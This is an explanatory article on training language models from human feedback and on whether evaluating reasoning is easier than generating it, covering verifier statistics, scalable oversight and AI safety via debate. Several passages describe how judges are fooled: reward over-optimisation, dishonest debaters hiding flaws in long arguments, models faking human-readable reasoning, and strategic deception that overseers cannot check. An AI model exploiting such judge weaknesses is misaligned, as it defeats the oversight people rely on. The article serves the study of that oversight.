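# Learning to reason from human demonstrations and critiques: are AI models better at judging arguments than at making them?

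## How models learn from demonstrations and critiques, and what it means to compare making with judging

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to reason in part from people. People write worked solutions for them to imitate, choose between their answers, score their arguments and point out their mistakes. A model trained this way can produce its own answer, proof or argument, which is called *generation*, and it can judge existing reasoning, which is called *evaluation*.

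Many plans for supervising AI depend on the claim that judging reasoning is easier than producing it. If so, people might be able to check a proof they could never have written, and a model that has learned to judge from human experts might check, select and even train a model that reasons better than those experts do. The claim is clearly true for some tasks, such as sudoku, where checking a solution takes less time than finding one. It is hard to see why it should hold for others, such as making a ten-year economic forecast. Experiments are needed to find out whether it holds for language models, but they are difficult, partly because of how models learn and partly because some of the arithmetic is easy to get wrong.

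### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The trained model continues text well, but the text it learned from contains many bad arguments as well as good ones.

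Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss and changes the text. The model now sees prompts, each followed by a *demonstration*, a worked example of a good response. For a prompt x and a demonstration made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on this stage of training that developers usually mask the prompt, so that only the response tokens count and the model learns to write responses, not prompts. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about ten thousand good human-written examples could be enough for a state-of-the-art model. Today strong models write most of the demonstrations, though people still supply them for unfamiliar work such as medicine and law. The sum above doesn't mark which tokens matter, so a wrong sign that ruins a proof counts as one mispredicted token, just as a "hence" does where the expert wrote "so".

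Training on preferences drops the idea of a single right text. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

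P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the annotator will pick A is 50%. When A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. Training maximises the predicted probability of the choices people made, so the loss for a pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't take into account whether a response is true. If annotators reliably prefer a confident wrong proof to a hesitant right one, the reward model that best fits their choices will give the wrong proof a higher score.

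In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rejection sampling and best-of-N sampling are cruder ways to use the score. In rejection sampling, developers generate ten to thirty or more responses per prompt, keep the best by score and fine-tune the model on those. In best-of-N sampling, they skip the fine-tuning and return the highest-scoring response.

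A *verifiable task* is one whose answer a program, a proof checker or an answer key can check, so no reward model is necessary. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the standard recipe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, and a checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The training signal for a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the signal is about +1.7 for each right response and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight get the same mark, the model learns nothing from the problem. The procedure reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including wrong responses.

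A rubric falls between an answer key and a reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a model judges whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if the weights are +5, +3 and −2, a response that meets the +5 criterion, misses the +3 criterion and commits the fault weighted −2 scores (5 − 2)/(5 + 3) = 3/8.

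### What feedback tells the learner, and what it costs

A demonstration contains the most text but the least information about the model being trained. It shows one good line of reasoning from question to answer, but not where the model's own reasoning went wrong or how bad the alternatives were.

A preference is feedback on the learner's own work, but it carries only one bit of information. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) complained in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison to produce that bit. A rating carries more, depending on the scale. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate critiques of philosophical and other positions. Each rating consisted of seven scores: how central the attacked point was, how strongly the critique hit it, whether the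 critique's claims were correct, how clear it was, how much of it contributed nothing, whether it stuck to a single issue, and an overall mark. For short texts, this took 5 to 15 minutes. A learner given 0.1 for correctness still has to work out which claim was false.

A written *critique* supplies exactly that: what is wrong, and why. One of the examples from Saunders and colleagues concerns a story about a quiet king. A model summarised the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was a single sentence, that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in *Minecraft*. No "B is better than A" could have conveyed that. The catch is that the training methods above have no slot for a sentence of criticism. Developers have to convert it first, typically by having a model revise its answer in the light of the critique and then training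 on the revision, or on the pair of old and new versions. (A critique can also serve as a demonstration, when the task to learn is critiquing itself.)

A few studies have timed annotators, and their results agree only in part. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used short summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing the better of two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, writing feedback on one took 182.5, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5. The critique therefore took almost as long as the demonstration and about three times as long as the choice. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a much smaller gap between critique and choice for long answers about source documents. A preference alone took 419 seconds. Marking the good and bad passages in both answers, saying what was good or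 bad about them and then giving the preference took 455, or 9% more.

Two differences probably explain most of the discrepancy. First, when answers are long, reading them takes most of the effort, and an annotator who has read closely enough to choose has already noticed the faults. Second, CH-Wang and colleagues mostly let people tick faults on a prepared list, whereas the Reddit annotators had to write prose.

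Neither study timed anything as hard as a proof or a philosophical argument, where writing a demonstration is likely to take much longer than giving other kinds of feedback. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on a model fine-tuned with expert ratings of arguments, describes writing out exemplary reasoning in full as far more demanding for an expert than judging whether a critique is good, and gives this as a reason for training on ratings alone. Apart from the time involved, an expert can only write a demonstration of a task they are able to do.

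### Several jobs under one name

"Evaluation" covers at least five activities, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

Checking the final answer is the narrowest kind of judging. The judge compares the last line with an answer key or, if there is no key, decides whether the line is right. The comparison is not trivial, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but a program that compares strings will treat them as different. A judge can also check whether each step in the reasoning is sound. Developers train reward models for this with a label of correct, neutral or incorrect at the end of every step, while an answer-level model gets one label for the whole solution. The two kinds of check give different results whenever a model reaches a correct answer by flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether such a solution counts as a success or an error depends entirely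 on what the designer meant to reward.

A judge can rate a piece of reasoning by scoring it on a scale, or rank several pieces from best to worst. A judge who scores everything two points too high rates inaccurately but can still rank perfectly. A judge can also seem good at separating good answers from bad across a whole test just by noticing which questions are hard, yet be unable to pick the better of two answers to the same question.

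Writing a critique differs from other kinds of judging because it is also a kind of making. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on four separate tasks: answering the question, saying whether an answer contains flaws, writing a critique that names a flaw, and saying whether a given critique is valid and helpful. The separation matters because a model might detect that an answer is flawed but be unable to explain the flaw. It could then reject bad work but not help a person see what is wrong with it.

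A yes-or-no judge can reject sound reasoning (*false rejection*) or approve flawed reasoning (*false acceptance*), and judges differ in which error they make more often. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and a language model that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Checking programs written by models tend to be strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that test whether an AI agent has completed a task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones, and all 19 models showed the same imbalance. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, about 90% or more of false rejections came from programs that rejected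 every solution, so much of the apparent strictness did not come from careful checking.

### Why the two accuracies do not compare

A model that solves 60% of problems and correctly classifies 78% of solutions as sound or flawed isn't necessarily better at judging than at reasoning. Papers and press releases often invite readers to conclude that it is.

The same judge can be more or less accurate than a generator, depending on how often the generator is right. Say a judge accepts 90% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones, roughly as the language model did on MATH-500. If the generator is right 60% of the time, then out of every 100 solutions the judge correctly accepts 54 of the 60 sound ones and rejects 24 of the 40 flawed ones. Its accuracy is 78%, which is 18 points higher than the generator's. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the judge correctly accepts 85.5 of the 95 sound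 solutions and rejects 3 of the 5 flawed ones, for an accuracy of 88.5%. That is lower than the generator's 95%, which the judge could match by approving every solution.

| Sound solutions (the generator's accuracy) | Judge's accuracy | Best constant verdict | Sound among accepted | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 80% (reject all) | 36% | +16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 60% (accept all) | 77% | +17 points |
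| 95% | 88.5% | 95% (accept all) | 98% | +3 points |

The top row shows most clearly how comparing the two accuracies can overstate the advantage of judging. The generator is weak, and the judge's accuracy is 46 points higher. But a judge that rejected every solution without reading it would score 80%, and almost two thirds of the solutions this judge approves are flawed.

For this judge the crossover comes when about 86% of solutions are sound. Below that it looks better than the generator, and above it looks worse. The crossover has nothing to do with whether its verdicts are useful. To see that, look at what survives the judge. If π is the share of sound solutions, a the acceptance rate for sound ones and f the rate of false acceptance, then the share of accepted solutions that are sound is

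aπ / (aπ + f(1 − π))

This exceeds π whenever a is larger than f. So although the judge in the bottom row is less accurate than accepting every solution, using it as a filter still raises the share of sound solutions from 95% to nearly 98%, while discarding a tenth of the sound ones.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as the share of correct solutions among those a judge accepts, minus the solver's own accuracy. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of solver and judge, having the solver generate solutions until the judge accepted one, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the improvement in accuracy well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts. When the same model solves and judges, the improvement is a *self-filtering gain*, which changes with the model's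 size.

Saunders and colleagues had avoided the problem differently, by comparing the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answer the same model picked as the best of N. Both numbers measure answer quality, and because the candidates all respond to the same question, the judge gets no credit for spotting hard questions. Yin and colleagues use a simpler correction when evaluating a judge alone. They add the acceptance rate for valid solutions to the rejection rate for invalid ones and subtract 100, so that a judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero and a perfect judge scores 100. On this scale, the judge in the table scores 50 in every row, and GPT-6 Astra's programs score 62.

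The same arithmetic applies whenever a model grades solutions, so the share it accepts can misstate the generator's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, originally from medical statistics, that subtracts f from the share the judge accepts and divides the result by a − f. In the middle row, our judge accepts 70 of 100 solutions, and (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 recovers the true 60%. In the top row, it accepts 50 of 100, so without the correction we would report 50% accuracy for a generator whose true accuracy is 20%.

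All of this treats a and f as fixed properties of the judge, but they also depend on the generator, because better reasoners make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that as generators become stronger, judges catch substantially fewer of their errors and recognise correct work only slightly more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved. If the judge in the middle row rejected only 17% of wrong answers and nothing else changed, the share of sound solutions among those it accepts would drop from 77% to 62%, only two points higher than with no filter. A judge whose error rates were measured on last year's generator may be nearly useless on this year's, and its published accuracy would not show this.

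### Filtering, training and certifying

The underlying research problem is *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient to align a model in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. All three definitions concern work that people cannot easily or affordably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight methods in production.

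Most of the proposals give a judge, human or machine, some form of help. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that these proposals depend on the help being simpler to evaluate than the original work. They also gave an example where it might not be. How to solve climate change may depend on hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how people use it, and filtering requires the least accuracy. A judge that accepts too many flawed solutions can still improve a set of candidates, as long as it accepts sound solutions at a higher rate than flawed ones and people have the resources to generate more.

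Training asks for something different, and accuracy is an uncertain guide to it. If the errors of the judge in the table fell at random, they would roughly halve the strength of the training signal, by the formula that Gupta and Joshi give, and the model would still learn in the right direction. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them; this is one road to *over-optimisation*, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions against a range of judges and found that the judge in closest agreement with a reference was often not the best teacher. On the medical questions, one judge agreed better with the reference than another did, yet the model it trained scored 0.37 against 0.46. Very weak judges did do damage. (The references were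 themselves frontier models, so agreement with them is not the same as being right.)

Certifying is the hard case. Someone relies on a particular proof or safety argument because the judge approved it, so only the share of approved work that is sound matters. For that share to reach 99% when 60% of solutions are sound, our judge would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 40% to about 1.4%. If only 20% were sound, it would have to cut the rate to 0.2%. Requiring a second judge of the same quality to agree raises the middle row only from 77% to 88%, even assuming the two err independently. Real judges fall short of that independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine frontier models, voting together, were worth about two independent votes.

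## What theory says about whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reason for expecting checking to be easier comes from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm counts as quick if it runs in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly in this sense. NP is the class for which it can quickly check a solution that someone hands over. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker H such that

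the answer to q is yes ⇔ some short string x makes H(q, x) = 1

The string x is a *certificate*. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most theorists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some solutions are quick to check but, at least in the worst cases, slow to find.

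Applying this to arguments and research requires assuming that the criterion is precise enough for someone to write H down, and that the certificate is complete, so the checker can reach a verdict from q and x alone. The definition also guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, but the definition doesn't guarantee a short proof that a puzzle has none. Similarly, a critic can prove that an argument contains an error by pointing at it, but there is usually no such certificate that an argument is free of errors.

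### A number, a proof, a refrigerator and a philosophical argument

Factoring satisfies both assumptions. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Much of the internet's security depends on this difficulty.

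A program can check a proof written in a formal language by comparing each line with a fixed list of rules. If every line follows the rules, the proof is valid, though someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what people meant by the theorem. Proofs written for human readers leave out steps, so they don't contain everything needed to check them this way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal gap. Reading Kempe's proof was surely easier than inventing it, but reading it wasn't enough to establish whether it was right.

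The refrigerator example comes from John Wentworth, who works on the foundations of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A reader of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) asked in the comments whether AI would have to solve problems outside NP, and Wentworth answered that most real problems are outside it. Suppose you want the refrigerator that is best for you by your own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a checker for that, because neither what you say you want nor what you buy is the same as what you value. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help, since you couldn't tell whether its assumptions about your values were correct.

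Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all, let alone a hard one. With a scoring function that was quick to compute, the problem would be easy, because a buyer could score every refrigerator and buy the best one. The objection seems right, and it makes the borrowed theorem look even less relevant, because the buyer lacks a criterion and a faster computer wouldn't supply it.

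In software, whether a program sorts a list correctly is a precise question, but whether it does what the customer wanted often isn't. Wentworth remarks that writing down what the customer wanted in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, argues that verification is now the harder problem, because any test is only a proxy for what the user intended and training widens the gap between the two.

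A philosophical argument meets neither condition. Take the argument that a perfect copy of your brain would be you, because it would have all your memories, and memories are what make you the person you are. Anyone can check that the conclusion follows, but the premise about memories is disputed, and no program H settles it. The certificate is also incomplete, because the best objection may be one that neither the author nor the judge has thought of. Whether the copy would be you is a *conceptual question*, one with no accessible answer key and no agreed method, on which arguments are the main way to make progress. Complexity theory gives no reason to think that judging such an argument is easier or harder than making it.

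### The producer picks the case

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the NP argument is circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The post's counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

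One commenter on the post replied that this compares two different problems. If you fix a yes-or-no question and allow any valid form of proof, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the solver's method. This is mathematically correct but not very reassuring, because an overseer who is weaker than the model can't run the model's method.

In the halting example, a programmer who wants a program that halts can write one with no loops, but the judge has to deal with whatever program turns up. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, describes the same imbalance in formal grammars, the rules that define programming languages. With a context-free grammar, a common kind, producing some legal string takes time proportional to the length of its derivation, while a standard method of parsing, or analysing, a given string takes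 time proportional to the cube of the string's length. Yet generation can become as hard as parsing or harder when the string has to express a particular meaning. Peyrichou therefore rejects the slogan that generating is easy and parsing hard. The parser is always constrained by the input it is given, while the producer may or may not face constraints.

A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated this with a pile of sand. Anyone can make a pile more than 6 inches tall by making one 12 inches tall, but deciding whether someone else's 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies takes precise instruments and a philosophical view about what "tall" means. The commenter thought this didn't matter much for delegating work, because the judge can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a judge who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Websites do something similar when they let users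 write in Markdown, a simple formatting language, instead of raw HTML, which can hide harmful code.

Sending unclear work back lowers the rate of false acceptance but raises the rate of false rejection. This is worthwhile when the generator can easily try again. However, some good work can't be made obviously good, and on conceptual questions that might be true of most good work. The policy also doesn't catch work that looks clear but is wrong.

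Wentworth's main concern was the second limit, especially where someone is trying to fool the judge. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The objector replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if a single error were punished by death. The objector's more important point was that it may be very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a hole once someone points it out, and AI systems will be able to do that. The objector had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once it was explained.

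Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that stay hard to see after someone has pointed them out. Not having seen any is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The objector suggested looking for cases that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. If Alice says that a program is vulnerable and the judge can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the program. This test works well for software, but a philosopher who sees a flaw in an argument has no comparable way to demonstrate it.

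A third participant noticed that people can't know when to stop just from having flaws pointed out. The AI finds a problem, people fix it, and the AI looks again. At some point it reports that everything is fine, and people again have a claim they can't check.

### Easier is not the same as easy

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, is the best-known defender of the view that evaluation is easier than production in most fields. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the alignment pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that verification is much, much easier than generation "in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Christiano also said that it's far easier to confirm that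 general relativity explains the known observations than to invent it, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy papers and alignment ideas, but admitted that the evidence there is less objective.

These are one researcher's impressions, not measurements. They are still hard to dismiss, because scientific fields could hardly function if recognising good work took as much talent as producing it. But in most of the convincing examples, people can check the work by running or measuring something.

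Wentworth replied that much of expertise is knowing what to ask. Someone who can't program can see whether a program works, but won't think to ask whether the next programmer will be able to change it. In the 2024 post, Wentworth extends this to household objects, claiming that if you pick one at random from Wentworth's house and research it deeply, it will usually turn out to be bad in ways that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the comments, Wentworth gave the example of a sore neck, which came from a badly placed screen and took some investigation to explain. If buyers can't see such faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them, and the same would be true of alignment research that people delegate to AI.

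The most pointed objection, from a commenter who broadly shares Christiano's outlook, was that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy, while Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than producing. On this view, the faults a refrigerator's owner missed count against Christiano's claim only if making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another reader added that you can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that for a dangerous AI system, a single property that is both essential and hard to check is enough to block delegation, and gave strategic deception as a candidate.

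Both sides have a point, because their claims matter for different uses of a judge. Christiano's claim is the relevant one if people only want to filter a model's work or decide whether to delegate, since those uses depend on how hard checking is compared with producing. But if they want to certify that a system is safe, checking can still be too hard even if building the system would have been harder.

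Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about alignment research in 2022, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike's proposal to build AI that does alignment research. Wentworth said that selecting for proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that how bad this is depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is far easier than generating it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in some fields where everything rests on complicated judgements, and that alignment is "somewhere in the middle". Wentworth's explanation was that evaluation is easy where a field already has robust mathematical definitions of the things it studies, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano answered that good definitions are themselves easier to recognise than to come up with.

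Wentworth then tried a counting argument, starting with the set of all possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. Requiring the proposals to actually be good adds another complicated condition, and in a space that large each such condition shrinks the set exponentially. In another participant's illustration, 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a document drawn at random from the promising ones would be correct with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

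Christiano objected that the argument proves too much, since it applies equally to human authors and would imply that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive and wrong. This seems decisive against the numbers, though not against the worry, because a count of documents gives the share of sound ones only if the author picks at random, and neither people nor models write that way. Wentworth replied that people can inspect how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process and not just the output, whereas a model could fake a human-readable train of thought. They ended by agreeing that they disagreed about whether being better at evaluation makes delegation easier before evaluation is nearly perfect.

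Two other comments in the thread are worth keeping. Leike distinguished accepting only good proposals from accepting all the good ones, and said that the first matters much more, because more computing power can make up for proposals wrongly thrown away. Leike doubted that unassisted people could meet even that standard, and put more hope in people with AI assistance. Another participant asked what it had cost to learn to recognise a good cipher. Given everything cryptographers knew about possible attacks by then, designing AES, the standard modern cipher, may have taken a tenth as much effort as acquiring that knowledge. On this accounting, evaluation looks cheap only because a whole field paid for it in advance. (The figure of a tenth was a guess.)

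### Research that neither experiments nor proofs can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides alignment research by the tools available for evaluating it. He is most optimistic about automating research that can be tested by experiment or by formal methods. Neither helps much with *conceptual* research. His plan is to automate the research that is easier to evaluate, do a great deal of it, and use the results to help automate the conceptual part safely.

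In the comments, Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent track record, or at least a better one than in philosophy or futurism. One reply attributed the difference to the direct evidence available in science. Scientists who work out an answer early, from hints and indirect evidence, can collect more and more direct evidence until everybody else has to accept it. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others who agree. If this is right, training on expert ratings of arguments may be risky too, because the experts came through that process.

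Another reply returned to the asymmetry between "yes" and "no". If a model says a paper is missing a key concept and names it, a researcher can usually confirm that the concept matters, but if the model says the paper looks fine, the researcher learns very little. Someone training a model to produce verifiable insights therefore couldn't check whether it was constantly missing others. Carlsmith responded that this problem isn't specific to alignment, provided the model isn't deliberately holding back. A developer who asks for a better network architecture can test the model's suggestion, but can't test whether it missed better ones. The comparison is fair, but missing a better architecture means losing some efficiency, while missing a flaw in a safety argument could do much more harm.

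Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They define *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* as those that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The second condition is more worrying. Without clear criteria, judges might only disagree, and averaging more of their judgements would help. But if their errors all lean the same way, the average will be wrong and still look reliable.

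### Debate before a judge who makes no mistakes

Most of the people in this dispute accept that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find. *Debate* is a proposed method of supervision built on that premise. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

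Irving and colleagues studied which problems such a game could settle in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that returns 1 or 0. One debater, Alice, wants H to return 1, and the other, Bob, wants it to return 0. The problems H can settle depend on how many statements it receives.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
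| One, by Alice | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, in turn | some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂ … gives H = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a board game such as Go, provided the number of turns is limited. The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form in the last row, with "some" and "every" alternating in front of a quick check. Alice makes the choices marked "some" and Bob makes the choices marked "every". If the whole statement is true, Alice can always keep it true whatever Bob does, and if it's false, Bob can always keep it false. So with perfect play the right side wins, and H only has to evaluate the final position.

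The paper's best illustration is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. Bob asks her to split the total into the primes below 32 and those from 32 to 63. The true counts are 11 and 7, but hers must add up to 19, so at least one must be false. She gives 11 and 8. Bob challenges the 8, and she has to split it again. After six halvings, the dispute is about a single number, such as 57, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that 57 is divisible by 3, and Alice loses. The judge only has to add up pairs of figures and test one number, without counting any primes. The same would be true for numbers up to a billion, which would take 30 halvings.

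A single debate is thus one path through a tree of possible arguments, and it's evidence about the whole tree only because both players would have taken a better path if there had been one. This requires Alice and Bob to have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and H to judge correctly wherever the debate ends. "AI safety via debate" calls its complexity results analogies and says that whether debate works with people is an empirical question.

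The prime example also shows how much depends on H, because a judge's average accuracy matters very little if the debaters can choose which question they end on. Suppose the judge is right about every number below 64 except 57, which looks prime, giving an accuracy of 98.4%. Alice claims 19 again, puts her one false prime at 57, and answers every other question truthfully. Bob can only follow the discrepancy to 57, where the judge rules for Alice.

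### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported trying debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and changed the rules to block all but one. The remaining problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*, was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

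Suppose an argument has 100 steps, that it needs all of them, and that an expert who examines any one step is 99% sure it is sound. If the steps are independent, the argument is wholly sound with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the argument is more likely wrong than right, and the honest debater knows it. But debate requires pointing to the flaw, and a step picked at random has only a 1% chance of being flawed. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the judge will almost certainly find it sound. Wentworth gave a similar example in which 100 workers build a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. After it fails, none of them can tell whether they did their own job properly.

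The chance that the argument is sound depends heavily on whether errors in its steps are independent. If the doubts all stem from one shared assumption, so that the steps are either all right or all wrong, the argument is 99% likely to be sound. If exactly one step must be wrong, the argument is certain to be unsound. Each step looks the same to the judge whichever case holds.

The two obvious rules a judge could adopt for such situations both fail. If an argument stands until someone identifies a bad step, dishonest debaters win by making long, intricate arguments. If the judge rejects long arguments whenever the opponent has general doubts, true conclusions that need long arguments lose too. More confidence in each step would help, but for a 100-step argument to be 95% likely to be sound, every step would need to be about 99.95% certain. Few steps in philosophy or in forecasts about AI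 are close to that certain.

This is consistent with the PSPACE theorem, which assumes unlimited computing power, because with that much power Bob would find the flaw. The problem arises when the honest debater is about as capable as the dishonest one, which is the realistic case if both are copies of the same model.

### Debaters with limited power and judges with limited time

In the 2018 debate protocol, the honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement for a large class of problems. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does only about as much work as solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less.

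Their model represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes or no to a question. A long computation may consult it many times. For example, an AI might draft a contract in which an expert has to approve every sentence, but no expert will read every draft in full during training. Their first theorem shows that if a computation takes T steps and uses an amount S of memory, the debaters can settle its result with about T log T work each, while the judge does about S log T work and consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is. The idea resembles the prime example. Alice states what was in memory halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about one step, which a person then judges. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

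Later theorems in the paper let the oracle answer randomly, as people sometimes seem to, and let the models propose their own solutions. The guarantee is then that the honest side wins with a probability above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Taking the majority verdict of repeated debates raises that probability. If the honest side has a two-in-three chance of winning each debate, the majority of 25 independent debates is right about 96% of the time.

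The theorem assumes that the honest debater can write out its reasoning in full, in steps that careful human analysis could check one by one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as a key limitation. The assumption rules out obfuscated arguments, since both debaters can check every step. It probably also rules out an expert's intuition that a line of research is a dead end. The judge's oracle defines what is correct, so a step counts as right if people would approve it after reflection. The theorem is therefore about reaching the verdict that extensive human judgement would have reached. On a conceptual question, that verdict may be the best anyone can hope for, but it could still be false.

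Brown-Cohen and others proposed *prover–estimator debate* in 2025 to counter obfuscation. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim until it reaches one small enough for a person to judge. For the 100-step argument, Bob can answer 99% for every step and 37% for the conclusion. If Alice built the argument without knowing where the flaw is, she can't show that any of his numbers is wrong, so she fails to establish her conclusion.

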